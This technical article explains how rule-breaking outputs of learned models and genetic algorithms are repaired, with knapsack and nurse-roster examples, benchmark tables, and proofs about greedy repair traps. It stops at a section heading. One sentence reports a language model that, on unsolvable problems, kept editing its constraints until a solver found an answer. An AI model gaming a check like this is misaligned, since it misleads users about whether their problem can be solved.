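# Repairing outputs of learned and search-based systems that break hard constraints

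## What repair is and how to judge it

In optimisation and machine learning, repair means changing an answer that breaks a rule until the rule holds. Suppose a hospital ward needs two nurses every night, and a program draws up a cheap weekly roster with only one nurse on Wednesday night. The ward cannot use it. A simple repair is to find each gap and book an agency nurse to fill it. The roster then meets the rule but costs a little more.

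Learned models and heuristic searches (methods that look for good answers without guaranteeing the best) often produce answers that break hard constraints. Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well on example cases, but it doesn't force new outputs to satisfy the constraints. People use such methods anyway because they are fast. Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge point out in *Only Project Once* (2026) that when the same kind of problem recurs under changing conditions, a trained network can come close to a conventional solver's quality in a small fraction of the time. Repair is meant to make the fast answer usable. It should be judged by how much of what the user wanted survives and whether anyone can still see that the model got it wrong.

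### The terms

A *hard constraint* is a condition that an output must satisfy to be usable, such as having two nurses on duty every night. A *soft constraint* is a condition that an output may break, but the program adds a penalty to the objective when it does. A nurse's wish to have Friday off is usually a soft constraint. An output is *feasible* if it satisfies every hard constraint and *infeasible* otherwise, and the *feasible set* contains all feasible outputs. The *intended objective* is what the user wants to maximise or minimise, which can differ from the score the program computes. For example, a ward manager may want a low wage bill and rested staff, while the program adds up only wages.

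The *raw output* is what the model or search produces before any repair, and the *repaired output* is what the user receives afterwards. A *repair operator* maps any raw output to a feasible one and leaves feasible ones unchanged. The agency rule is a repair operator, and so is removing items from an overfull knapsack, lowest value per unit of weight first, until the rest fit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, also require that the repair change the answer by no more than a fixed multiple of the size of the violation, and they use this to bound the loss in quality.

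The *repair distance* is the distance between the raw output and the repaired one, and a *projection* is a repair that returns the nearest feasible point under a stated distance. Suppose two machines must together produce exactly 10 units, and a network outputs 7 and 5. Under straight-line distance, the projection takes one unit from each, giving 6 and 4 at a repair distance of about 1.41. Scaling both down in proportion gives 5.83 and 4.17, which is also feasible but slightly further from the raw output. Neither method accounts for cost. If the first machine costs twice as much per unit to run as the second, taking both surplus units from the first gives 5 and 5, which is cheaper than the other two repairs but further from the raw output.

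Whether an output counts as feasible depends on the checker. Computed numbers seldom satisfy an equation exactly, so the checker has a *tolerance*, the largest amount by which an output can miss a constraint and still pass. Aebersold and colleagues typically use 0.001 or 0.0001. Their own repair can fall short of the definition, because for a curved constraint it takes at most ten straight-line steps towards the feasible set once training is over, and the output may still miss after the last one. They also warn that an inaccurate checker leads the repair to satisfy the wrong constraint. Some feasible sets are also hard to reach, and *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) notes that repair can be as difficult as the original problem.

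### Penalties, rejection and construction

A penalty adds an amount to the score for each violation, and whether it prevents violations depends on its size. If a nurse costs £200 a night and the penalty for each missing nurse is £150, the cheapest roster is an empty one. A penalty above £200 fixes this, but in other problems no finite weight is large enough. For example, to minimise x² subject to x = 1, we might replace the constraint with a penalty of w(x − 1)². The minimum is then at x = w/(1 + w), which is 0.9 for a weight of 9 and 0.99 for a weight of 99, but never reaches 1. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes more generally that a finite penalty need not enforce a constraint exactly. Very large weights also cause trouble, because they make the objective negligible in the score.

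Penalties remain popular all the same. In *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Optimisation Problems*, a thesis largely about nurse rosters for a British hospital, Aickelin (1999) writes that they can handle any number and kind of constraints, and that they keep infeasible answers in the search, where two of them may combine into a feasible one. However, a slightly infeasible but otherwise excellent answer can dominate the search, which then ends without a usable roster. Aickelin also repeats an older rule of thumb that a penalty should be close to the cost of repairing the infeasible answer to make it feasible.

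Rejection throws infeasible outputs away and samples again. If a share p of outputs is feasible and the draws are independent, the first success comes on draw k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. The average number of draws is 1/p, which is two when half the outputs are feasible and a hundred when one in a hundred is. Some runs take much longer than average. To be 95% sure of at least one feasible output takes 5 draws when p is 0.5 and 299 when p is 0.01. The expected number of draws also depends on p for the specific problem. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half its problems and 1% of the time on the other half, its average p is 0.455, but the average number of draws is about fifty rather than the two that this p suggests. Rejection does let people count failures, since they can log every discarded output as a violation. Repair needs only one draw, but somebody has to write the repair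 for each kind of problem, and Aickelin found no general guidelines for doing so.

Construction uses a form of output that cannot break the constraint. For example, the program can put the nurses in order instead of filling in the roster directly. A fixed routine then adds them to the roster in that order until each night has two. Researchers on genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate answers, call such a routine a decoder. A decoder does not always guarantee a feasible roster. Aickelin's decoders could not ensure one under the hospital's constraints, so the method still needed a penalty for rosters that broke them.

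In neural networks, it is hard to separate repairing an output from constructing a feasible one in the first place. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes networks that pass an unconstrained result through a fixed projection to produce their output. *Pinet* (2025) also ends its networks in a projection layer and calls the results feasible by design. The same projection would be called repair if it were added after training. Layers that guarantee feasibility usually need constraints of a known, simple form, such as linear or convex ones (roughly, a convex feasible set has no dents or holes).

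### Why an infeasible answer can beat the best one

In the roster example, a staff nurse costs £200 a night and an agency nurse costs £300. The ward has enough staff nurses to fill all fourteen places.

| Roster | Cost | Difference from cheapest feasible roster |
|---|---|---|
| Program's roster, one place empty | £2,600 | −7.1% |
| Program's roster after repair | £2,900 | +3.6% |
| Cheapest feasible roster | £2,800 | 0 |
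| Empty roster after the same repair | £4,200 | +50% |

The program's roster undercuts the cheapest feasible one by £200 for the plain reason that it leaves out a nurse. The same thing can happen in any constrained problem. Ignoring a constraint opens up more options, and the best of a larger set of options is never worse than the best of a part of it. So the £300 that the repair added to the bill falls into two parts. Of this, £200 is the price of obeying the rule, which a perfect planner would have paid too. The other £100 is damage, the premium for an agency nurse where a staff nurse would have done. In symbols, with f for cost, x for the raw output, R(x) for the repaired one and f* for the lowest feasible cost:

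f(R(x)) − f(x) = [f(R(x)) − f*] + [f* − f(x)]

Only the first bracket is a loss to the user, and even that may include faults already in the raw output.

Infeasible outputs also score well on cost in published results. On a power-grid benchmark in Aebersold and colleagues, a method called FSNet had an average cost of about a quarter of the leading method's, but none of its outputs was feasible. *Optimization Learning* (2025), which also deals with power grids, avoids this problem by adding a realistic price for each violation to the cost before comparing it with the optimum.

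### What to compare a repaired answer with

The *optimality gap* is the relative difference between an output's objective value and the best feasible value, or a good reference value when the best is unknown. It is a better yardstick than the raw score. For a cost, the gap is (f(R(x)) − f*)/|f*|, so the repaired roster's gap is 100/2,800, or 3.6%.

A feasibility rate does not show how large the gap is. *Convex-SKM-Net* (2026) compares four training set-ups of SnareNet, a network with a built-in repair. All four were 100% feasible to within 0.001, but their mean gaps ranged from 4.7% to 13.1%, depending on how long training lasted and whether it began with loosened constraints. Aebersold and colleagues report a starker difference between two networks that used the same repair. On a synthetic problem whose best possible value is 0, the network whose training took account of the repair averaged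 0.00, while the one that got the repair only after training averaged 19.47. Both were about 100% feasible.

A small gap may be due to the repair rather than the original output. The *repair-only baseline* applies the same repair to a random or trivial input to show how much of the quality the repair supplies by itself. For the ward, the trivial input is an empty roster, which the agency rule turns into one costing £4,200, so the program clearly contributed. If the rule had booked staff nurses first, the repaired empty roster would have cost £2,800, and the ward could have done without the program.

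Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, tested a highly cited method for the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a graph with no two directly linked. In this method, a trained neural network scores the points and a tree search turns the scores into a valid set, with help from routines that shrink the graph and improve the result. When random numbers replaced the network's scores, the sets were just as large. On one hard collection of graphs, they averaged 426.48 points with random numbers and 426.25 with the network's scores, though the two runs also differed in some search settings. The method uses search rather than repair in the strict sense, but the same test can be applied to repair.

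The comparison can also favour the model. *Erdos Goes Neural* (2020) looks for large cliques, groups whose members are all linked to each other, in Twitter data. A decoding routine reached an average approximation ratio of 0.821 (1 is optimal) using the trained network's probabilities and 0.513 using random ones. With five tries each, the ratios were 0.905 and 0.760. The extra tries cut the margin from 0.308 to 0.145, so a baseline that gets fewer tries than the model will make the model look better than it is.

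Feasibility after repair should also be compared with the *raw violation rate*, the share of raw outputs that are infeasible. Two programs may each deliver a hundred usable rosters in a hundred weeks, one after 3 repairs and the other after 90. The ward with 90 repairs depends on the agency rule nearly every week, so any flaw in that rule carries over into its rosters. The violation rate counts a roster short of one nurse the same as a roster short of ten, so the repair distance should be reported with it. A small gap together with a high violation rate suggests that the repair, rather than the program, may be producing the good rosters, which the repair-only baseline can test.

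### How repair can hide a violation

Repair removes constraint violations from an answer, but it can also remove the evidence of them. Sometimes the evidence is lost only in the reporting. A table that gives only feasibility after repair will show close to 100% for both good and useless models. When Aebersold and colleagues switched off both penalty terms in training, the raw outputs broke the constraints more and the objective collapsed, yet about 99% of outputs were still feasible after repair.

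Repair can also hide the raw output's errors during training. If the training score measures violations only after repair, a wildly wrong raw output counts the same as a nearly right one, as long as the repair fixed both. Aebersold and colleagues explain that when a network is trained through many repair steps, the leftover violation is close to zero, so penalizing it does not push the network toward better raw outputs. Penalizing the raw output's violations or the repair distance corrects this.

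A fault is harder to notice when a repair moves it instead of removing it. A repair aims to pass a list of checks, and an easy way to do so may be to break something the list doesn't cover. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had language models translate word problems into formal constraints for a solver. On 11 of the 14 problems that had no solution, a weaker model that was told only that the solver had found none kept editing its constraints until the solver found one.

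## Greedy repair in a genetic algorithm for the knapsack problem

The knapsack problem is to choose items with the greatest possible total value without exceeding a capacity limit. The multidimensional version has several limits at once. A van, for example, can carry only so much weight and volume, and each parcel uses up some of both. Zaubzer (2008), in *A Complete Archive Genetic Algorithm for the Multidimensional Knapsack Problem*, lists other uses of the model, such as choosing investment projects and allocating processors in distributed computers.

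Suppose there are n items and m resources. Item j has value pⱼ and uses an amount wᵢⱼ of resource i, which has capacity cᵢ. The variable xⱼ is 1 if item j goes in and 0 if it stays out. The problem is to

maximise Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ subject to Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ cᵢ for every resource i.

The knapsack problem is unusually well suited to repair because all values are positive and no item uses a negative amount of any resource. Removing items never makes a violation worse, and an empty knapsack always fits, so a repair that keeps removing items must succeed. Adding an item that fits always raises the value, so every optimum lies on the *boundary*, the set of feasible packings with no room for any further item.

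Here is a small example with a capacity of 7 for each resource:

| Item | Value | Use of resource 1 | Use of resource 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The best packing is A, C and D, which uses exactly 7 of each resource and is worth 23. A and B also use exactly 7 of each, but they are worth 22.

### How a genetic algorithm overfills the knapsack

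A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate packings, each written as a string of zeros and ones, and breeds new candidates from them. *A Genetic Algorithm for the Multidimensional Knapsack Problem* (Chu and Beasley, 1998) presents the best-known one for this problem. As Zaubzer describes it, the algorithm draws two packings at random and makes the better one a parent, then chooses a second parent the same way. *Crossover* builds a child by copying each digit from one parent or the other at random. *Mutation* then flips about two of the child's digits. The child replaces the worst packing in the population, unless the population already contains an identical one.

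Crossover and mutation ignore the capacities. Suppose the parents are A, B (written 1100) and A, C, D (1011). A child that takes B from the first parent and D from the second, but not C, is A, B, D (1101). It uses 8 units of one resource and 10 of the other, but only 7 of each are available. Its value is 26, which is higher than the optimum only because it exceeds the capacities.

This happens often. On average, a child's use of each resource is midway between its parents' use. If both parents are nearly full, a small deviation above that average pushes the child over a limit, and with more resources there are more limits to break. Mutation can break a limit more directly, since a packing on the boundary has no room for another item and changing a single 0 to a 1 always overfills it.

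Earlier genetic algorithms penalised overfull knapsacks or removed items at random until the rest fitted. Chu and Beasley's repair chooses the items by rank.

### The repair operator step by step

1. **Rank the items.** Before the search starts, compute each item's *pseudo-utility*, pⱼ / Σᵢ λᵢwᵢⱼ. This is its value divided by its weighted resource use, where λᵢ is the weight given to resource i.
2. **Drop.** If the knapsack is overfull, go through the packed items from the lowest pseudo-utility upward and remove each one until the rest fit.
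3. **Add.** Go through all the items from the highest pseudo-utility downward and put in every missing item that still fits.

With both weights set to 1, the pseudo-utilities in the example are 12/6 = 2.00 for A, 7/4 = 1.75 for C, 10/8 = 1.25 for B and 4/4 = 1.00 for D. The raw candidate A, B, D is overfull, so the drop phase removes D, which has the lowest rank. A and B then fill both capacities exactly, so the add phase cannot add C. The repaired packing is worth 22.

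If the repair had dropped B instead, A and D would have used 5 and 5, leaving room for C and giving the optimum of 23. Of the 4 points of value lost in the repair, 3 were unavoidable, because the value had to fall from 26 to at most 23 to meet the limits. The other point was lost because the drop phase evaluates each item alone, without checking what could fill the space freed by removing it.

Only the drop phase is strictly a repair operator, since it leaves feasible packings unchanged. The add phase also changes feasible packings, to improve them. Together, the two phases turn every candidate into a packing on the boundary of the feasible region, where the optimum must be.

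### Where the weights come from

Setting every weight to 1 treats a unit of each resource as equally valuable. This makes little sense if one resource is scarce and another is plentiful, or if one is measured in grams and another in tonnes. Chu and Beasley take their weights from a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractions of items, so xⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1. The relaxed problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Solving it also gives a *shadow price* for each resource, which is the rate at which the best relaxed value rises with that resource's capacity. A resource with spare capacity has a shadow price of zero.

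Suppose a single resource has a capacity of 5, the first item is worth 12 and uses 4 units, and the second is worth 6 and uses 3. The best relaxed packing is all of the first item and a third of the second, worth 14 in total. One more unit of capacity would fit another third of the second item, worth 2, so the shadow price is 2. Weighting each item's resource use by this price gives a pseudo-utility of 12/(2 × 4) = 1.5 for the first item and 6/(2 × 3) = 1 for the second.

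These numbers follow a general rule, which *The Multidimensional Knapsack Problem* (Puchinger, Raidl and Pferschy, 2007) proves. If the weights are the shadow prices, the relaxed solution packs every item with a pseudo-utility above 1 in full and leaves out every item below 1. Only items at exactly 1 can be split. In other words, an item is worth packing if its value exceeds the shadow price of the resources it uses.

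In the four-item example, shadow prices of 2.8 for the first resource and 0.4 for the second are one valid pair from a small range. They give pseudo-utilities of 1.09 for C, 1.00 for A and D, and 0.96 for B. B is now last, so the repair drops it, keeps A and D, and adds C to reach the optimum. Puchinger and colleagues also list four simpler ways to set the weights, including setting them all to 1 or dividing each use by the capacity. In this example, all four rank D last and so lead to the packing worth 22.

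Shadow prices don't always work this well. They do here because the best relaxed packing happens to contain only whole items. Puchinger and colleagues also took benchmark problems small enough to solve exactly and filled the knapsack greedily in an order derived from the relaxed solution. The result differed from the optimal packing in 9.8% of the items on average, and in 17.4% for the worst group of problems.

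### What Chu and Beasley tested

Chu and Beasley generated 270 random problems, 30 for each combination of 5, 10 or 30 resources and 100, 250 or 500 items. Kaliszewski (2017) describes their method in *Pareto suboptimal solutions to large-scale multiobjective multidimensional knapsack problems*. Each item's use of each resource is a random whole number up to about 1,000. Each resource's capacity is 25%, 50% or 75% of what all the items together would use. An item's value is its average resource use plus a random amount of up to 500, so valuable items tend to use more resources. This generally makes the problems harder, because fewer items clearly combine high value with low resource use.

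They also gave the problems to CPLEX, a commercial solver that can prove a packing optimal, with limits of half an hour and 42 MB of memory per problem. It solved every problem in only three of the nine groups. Almost two decades later, Kaliszewski used a newer version and solved nearly all the problems in two more groups, but none of those with 10 resources and 500 items, or with 30 resources and 250 or 500 items.

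Chu and Beasley report that their algorithm found high-quality packings with modest computing effort, and that it found better packings than a number of other heuristics. Raidl later agreed, in *An Improved Genetic Algorithm for the Multiconstrained 0–1 Knapsack Problem*, that the algorithm almost always found better packings in their experiments, but noted that the other heuristics were all much faster.

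Raidl also reprogrammed the algorithm and ran it once on each of the 270 problems, next to a modified version of his own. Since most of the optima were unknown, he measured the gap from the best relaxed value:

| Resources | Items | Chu and Beasley, at the start | Chu and Beasley, after a million candidates | Raidl's version, after a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 14.67% | 0.59% | 0.59% |
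| 5 | 250 | 14.65% | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 500 | 7.46% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.32% | 0.94% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 250 | 15.32% | 0.35% | 0.29% |
| 10 | 500 | 10.55% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 30 | 100 | 15.96% | 1.74% | 1.71% |
| 30 | 250 | 15.88% | 0.73% | 0.64% |
| 30 | 500 | 14.00% | 0.40% | 0.33% |

These gaps overstate the real loss, because a packing of whole items usually can't match the relaxed value. In *Empirical Analysis of Locality, Heritability and Heuristic Bias in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Raidl and Gottlieb (2004) report a gap of 0.425% on one problem with 5 resources and 100 items, even though their version of the algorithm found the known optimum in every run.

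### How much of the quality comes from the repair

The add phase is partly responsible for the small final gaps, because it raises the value of nearly any packing with spare capacity, even one produced by a poor search.

Raidl and Gottlieb provide something close to a repair-only baseline. They took three problems with 250 items and 10 resources, created a million packings by each of several methods without any search, and averaged the gaps from the relaxed value:

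| How they made each packing | Capacity 25% | Capacity 50% | Capacity 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add items in random order | 26.21% | 16.86% | 9.85% |
| Repair a random string of zeros and ones | 13.12% | 14.77% | 4.79% |
| Fill an empty knapsack by pseudo-utility, with the values slightly randomised | 5.35% | 3.00% | 1.57% |

The second row applies the drop and add phases to random strings, which contain about half the items. When the capacity is 25%, such a string holds about twice what fits. The drop phase removes about half of its items, starting with the worst, and this accounts for much of the solution's quality. When the capacity is 75%, a random string leaves a lot of room, and the add phase fills it with the best items available. At 50%, the string already roughly fits, so neither phase changes much and the result is only about two percentage points better than packing in random order.

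The third row is close to what the add phase does to an empty knapsack, and it beats the repaired random strings on all three problems. A random string leaves the repair with poor items that happen to fit. In the four-item example with weights of 1, the repair also does better from an empty knapsack than from the child A, B, D. The add phase puts in A, then C, then D (B doesn't fit), which is the optimum. Testing the repair only on random strings would therefore underrate it.

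The full search does better still, ending with an average gap of 0.26% on the 50% problem in Raidl and Gottlieb's version. However, the search had a million tries per run, while the table shows the average of single tries. The best of a million packings in random order had a gap of 10.29% on this problem, compared with an average of 16.86% for single packings. If repaired random strings vary in the same way, the best of a million would have a gap of around 7%, still far worse than the search. The best of a million randomised greedy fillings could come much closer to the search, since their gaps average 3.00% with a standard deviation of 0.91 points.

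Another genetic algorithm that Raidl and Gottlieb tested shows how well the search does without the ranking. It evolves the packing order for a decoder that has no information about which items are good value. On the same 50% problem it reached 0.30%, close to the 0.26% reached with ranked repair. On a much larger problem, with 2,500 items and 100 resources, it reached only 1.24%, compared with 0.05% for ranked repair. A long search could therefore almost make up for the missing ranking on the mid-sized problem, but not on the large one. Some of the advantage on the large problem may be due to the starting population, since the version with ranked repair also used the relaxed solution to choose its first packings.

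None of this appears in the algorithm's results. The algorithm computes a child's value only after the repair and adds only the repaired child to the population, so it keeps no record of how many children were overfull or by how much. The user still gets a packing that fits and can check it by adding up the resource use. The check needs no tolerance because the numbers are whole.

### Randomising the order of the items

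Chu and Beasley's ranking stays the same for the whole search, so the repair always makes the same choices and often undoes a mutation. For example, if a mutation adds D to the packing A, B, the repair with weights of 1 removes it again. Raidl and Gottlieb measured this effect on the 50% problem, using a mutation that flips each of the 250 digits with probability 1/250. After the drop and add phases, 76% of the mutated packings were identical to the originals. This mutation flips nothing about 37% of the time, so the repair must have cancelled about six in ten of the mutations that did flip something.

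A search can still escape from A, B if a mutation removes B, because the add phase then puts in C and D and reaches the optimum. But theorists have proved that greedy repair can trap a search on some knapsacks, and even where it doesn't, a fixed ranking wastes many of the search's attempts. These problems led several researchers to add some randomness to the order.

Raidl's version, in the last column of the table of 270 problems, was an early attempt. It ranks items by the fraction of each that the relaxed solution packs, and orders ties randomly. Many items tie because a relaxed problem with m resources always has an optimal solution that splits at most m items. With 5 resources and 500 items, such a solution packs at least 495 items either fully or not at all. The repair therefore removes the items that the relaxed solution left out entirely, in random order, before it removes any others.

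This version had the smaller final gap in seven of the nine groups, though usually by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. It was also faster on the problems with 500 items, where it needed on average about 93 times fewer candidates to reach a given quality. The speed probably comes more from its starting population, which consists of packings based on the relaxed solution, than from the shuffling. When Raidl gave Chu and Beasley's algorithm a similar starting population, it also improved faster, but its final packings were worse than with its original one. He suspected that the fixed ranking made the population too uniform.

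Martins (2024), in *Randomized heuristic repair for large-scale multidimensional knapsack problem*, keeps Chu and Beasley's pseudo-utilities but treats items with almost equal values as tied. The method scales the pseudo-utilities to run from 0 to 1 and rounds them to group similar items. Rounding to one decimal gives coarser groups than rounding to two. Whenever a full round of attempts produces no packing good enough to enter the population, the algorithm picks a group at random and either swaps two of its items in the ranking or shuffles the whole group. The idea is that the order of nearly tied items matters little. Such near-ties become more common as the number of resources grows.

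Martins tested the four combinations against the original fixed order on 11 problems with 100 to 2,500 items and 15 to 100 resources. Each problem had 30 runs, and each run stopped when it matched the best known value or had evaluated 100 million candidates. The table shows how far the results fell short of the best known value on six of the problems. Martins gives no unit for these gaps, but they only make sense in units of value.

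| Items | Resources | Best known value | Fixed order | Fine groups, shuffled | Coarse groups, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25 | 5,656 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 500 | 25 | 19,220 | 7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 18,806 | 11 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 1,500 | 25 | 58,087 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 81 |
| 1,500 | 50 | 57,295 | 95.5 | 90 | 124.5 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 95,237 | 265 | 278.5 | 341 |

All the methods solved the two easiest problems. On the other nine, the fixed order had the smallest gap, or tied for it, six times, and the best randomised version (shuffling within fine groups) did so five times. These two also tied on speed, with five fastest times each. Coarse groups did worse than both on eight of the nine, probably because they mix items whose merits differ. Martins concludes that all four variants improved on the original on Chu and Beasley's 270 problems, but the paper's table of results covers only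 the 11 others and doesn't support such a broad claim. On those 11, randomising the order made at best a small difference, for better or worse.

The starting population may matter more. On the largest problem, Martins's test with a fixed order ended 0.28% below the best known value. Twenty years earlier, Raidl and Gottlieb had also used a fixed order on this problem, but they based their starting packings on the relaxed solution. After only a million candidates, their algorithm was within 0.05% of the relaxed value, which is at least as high as the best known value. However, the two programs also differ in other details, and an earlier test by Raidl found that starting with better packings made the final result worse when the order was fixed.

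## How the choice of repair rule changes what a search finds

A repair rule decides which feasible packing replaces each overfull one, and so it affects which packings a search can easily reach. The effect is clearest in the simplest knapsack problem, where the only limit is on weight. He, Mitavskiy and Zhou (2014), in *A Theoretical Assessment of Solution Quality in Evolutionary Algorithms*, analyse three rules for it. Each removes one item at a time until the rest fit:

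- *Ratio-greedy repair* removes the item with the lowest value per unit of weight.
- *Profit-greedy repair* removes the item with the lowest value.
- *Random repair* removes any of the packed items with equal probability.

None of them adds items afterwards, as Chu and Beasley's operator does.

### Two traps

Suppose a knapsack has a capacity of 100. Item 1 has a value of 2 and a weight of 1, and item 2 has a value of 100 and a weight of 100, so together they are one unit too heavy. Ratio-greedy repair removes item 2 because it has less value per unit of weight (1 versus 2), which leaves a packing worth 2. The best packing is item 2 alone, worth 100. Profit-greedy repair finds it by removing item 1, and random repair finds it half the time.

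A bad repair matters more when the search cannot easily correct it later. For example, one very simple evolutionary algorithm keeps a single packing of n possible items, written as n binary digits. It flips each digit with probability 1/n, repairs the result, and keeps it if it is worth at least as much as the old packing. If the packing holds only item 1 and a mutation adds item 2, ratio-greedy repair takes item 2 out again. If a mutation removes item 1, the knapsack is empty and the algorithm rejects it. The algorithm can therefore switch to item 2 only if a single mutation removes item 1 and adds item 2. With two digits, this takes just four mutations on average.

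The search becomes much harder if there are nine copies of item 1. Together they are worth 18, and ratio-greedy repair removes item 2 as long as one copy is present. The algorithm rejects any packing with fewer copies because it is worth less. All ten digits must therefore flip at once, which takes ten billion mutations on average. With profit-greedy repair, only item 2's digit has to flip, which takes ten mutations on average.

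A search that uses profit-greedy repair can also get stuck. Suppose the capacity is again 100, and there is one heavy item with a value of 20 and a weight of 100, plus 100 light items, each with a value and weight of 1. The best packing is all the light items. If the algorithm holds the heavy item, profit-greedy repair removes every light item that a mutation adds. The other two rules can remove the heavy item instead, but the algorithm accepts the result only if at least 20 light items remain, and a single mutation almost never adds that many.

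The table shows the average number of mutations needed to get out of each trap:

| Repair rule | Stuck with nine copies of item 1 | Stuck with the heavy item |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio-greedy | 10 billion | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Profit-greedy | 10 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Random | 90 | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Ratio-greedy or profit-greedy, chosen by coin toss | 20 | 10²⁰ |

### What the proofs cover

He, Mitavskiy and Zhou study an evolutionary algorithm that keeps N packings, mutates one at a time and discards the worst. They conclude that none of the three repair rules guarantees this algorithm a fixed share α of the best value, however small α is. Such a guarantee would have to hold for every knapsack problem and every starting population, and the average number of packings evaluated would have to be polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of n.

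Their proof for ratio-greedy repair uses a larger version of the trap with nine copies. One item has a value and weight of n and fills the knapsack by itself. About αn small items are worth 1 each and weigh almost nothing, and the remaining items are too heavy to be useful. The search starts with all the small items, which together are worth just under a fraction α of the optimum. To escape, it must flip αn particular digits in one mutation. This has probability at most 1/n^(αn), so the average time grows exponentially.

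They use the trap with the heavy item against profit-greedy repair. They show that it also defeats a mixture of ratio-greedy and profit-greedy repair, and say that adding random repair to the mixture doesn't help. The trap defeats any rule that only removes items, because the light items must all come from a single mutation.

The paper gives no separate proof for random repair and refers back to the problem it used for ratio-greedy repair. That problem doesn't prove the claim for random repair, which sometimes removes all the small items before the large one and so escapes after a number of mutations roughly proportional to n². The conclusion still holds, because the heavy item traps random repair too.

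These results don't carry over directly to Chu and Beasley's operator. If a mutation removes the heavy item, their add phase immediately fills the knapsack with light items and reaches the optimum. The add phase doesn't help with the nine copies, because it would put back any copy that a mutation removed.

The proofs also concern the worst possible problem and starting point. *A Novel Genetic Algorithm using Helper Objectives for the 0-1 Knapsack Problem* (He, He and Dong, 2014) tests more ordinary cases. Its genetic algorithm picks one of the three rules at random for each overfull packing. The paper compares it with a greedy method that fills the knapsack once in order of ratio and once in order of value, then keeps the better result. On 20 random problems with 100 items, the genetic algorithm had a higher average value on 17 and tied on the other three. On a specially built problem with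 500 items and prescribed starting packings, all ten runs of the genetic algorithm ended at 83.4, while the greedy method reached 416.2. The genetic algorithm also reached 416.2 when it started from the greedy packings. None of the runs used only one rule, so the results don't show whether mixing the rules helped.

The greedy method always achieves at least half the best value. Suppose we fill the knapsack in order of ratio until an item doesn't fit. The packed items and that item are together worth at least as much as the optimum, so either the packed items or that item alone must be worth at least half of it.

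He, Mitavskiy and Zhou prove that an evolutionary algorithm can match this guarantee if it also keeps packings that do well on other measures, such as the average rank of their items by value or by ratio. The search can then pass through packings it would otherwise reject for their low total value. It needs a population of more than 3n packings, and the average number of evaluations grows no faster than Nn³. However, the greedy method gives the same guarantee after two fillings.

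### Repair against rejection

Repair can also be compared with *feasibility rules*, which leave infeasible candidates unchanged and rank them below all feasible ones. Feasible candidates are ranked by value, and infeasible ones by how little they violate the constraint. *Estimation of Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Chong and Yao, 2025) compares these rules with ratio-greedy repair, using an algorithm that keeps one packing. Because the algorithm starts from an empty knapsack, which is feasible, the feasibility rules here amount to rejecting every infeasible candidate.

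The paper uses three problems, KP1, KP2 and KP3, which can have any number of items n. With 12 items, the capacity is 10. Ten of the items each have a value and weight of 1. Item 1 has the highest ratio of value to weight, but it weighs 9⅓, so nothing else fits beside it. Item 2 weighs 9, is worth 5⅔ and has the lowest ratio. The problems differ only in the value of item 1. The last two columns show how the average time to find the best packing grows with n.

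| Problem | Value of item 1 (12 items) | Best packing | Greedy repair | Feasibility rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KP1 | 10 | Item 1 alone, or all the small items | At most like n | At least like n² |
| KP2 | 9⅔ | All the small items | At least like n^(n−1) | At most like n^(n−2) |
| KP3 | 11 | Item 1 alone | At most like n | At least like n^(n−1) |

On KP1 and KP3, search with repair finds an optimum quickly. Item 1 has the highest ratio, so when a mutation adds it, the repair removes every other item and leaves an optimal solution. With 12 items, adding item 1 takes 12 mutations on average.

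Rejection does worse on both. On KP1, it has about a 1/n chance of picking up item 2 and one small item early on. To escape, it usually has to remove both and add item 1 in one mutation, which takes about n³ attempts. These runs raise the average to at least the order of n². On KP3, the search often fills the knapsack with small items first. It then has to remove all of them and add item 1 at once, which takes about 800 billion mutations on average with 12 items.

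On KP2, the same behaviour puts repair at a disadvantage. Item 1 is now slightly worse than the full set of small items, but if a mutation adds it while the knapsack is still filling, repair can remove the small items collected so far. A substantial share of runs therefore end up with item 1 alone, however large n is. Rejection avoids this in all but about one run in n, because item 1 doesn't fit beside the small items.

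The average times on KP2 obscure a difference between rejection and repair. Both grow exponentially, but the average for rejection does so only because a few runs get stuck, and the others finish in polynomial time. Repair loses little value when it gets stuck. With 12 items it stops at 9⅔ out of 10, a gap of 3.3%, and the gap shrinks as n grows. The analysis doesn't count a nearly optimal packing as a success because it measures only the time to reach the exact optimum.

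### Repair against penalties

He, Mitavskiy and Zhou leave penalties out of their analysis because repair had been more efficient in earlier experiments on knapsack problems. The small examples above show why repair can, but need not, be more efficient than penalties.

Suppose the program subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of excess weight. In the trap with two items, any penalty between 2 and 100 solves the problem. The pair then scores more than item 1 alone, so the search accepts the pair and can remove item 1 in a later mutation. With nine copies of item 1, the penalty has to be between 2 and about 11, but a search with such a penalty avoids a trap that would keep ratio-greedy repair stuck for ten billion mutations.

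The penalty is much harder to set for KP3. Once the search holds all ten small items, it accepts adding item 1 only if the penalty is at most 1.18 per unit of excess weight. With a penalty that low, item 1 and one small item together score more than 11.6, although they are overweight by a third of a unit. The optimum scores only 11, so the search ranks the overfull knapsack above it. A penalty above 3 would prevent this, but it would also stop the search from adding item 1 to the ten small items. The program could instead use a low penalty and separately record the best feasible packing it finds. Greedy repair needs no such adjustment and always returns a packing that fits.

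### How the repair rule can decide which algorithm wins

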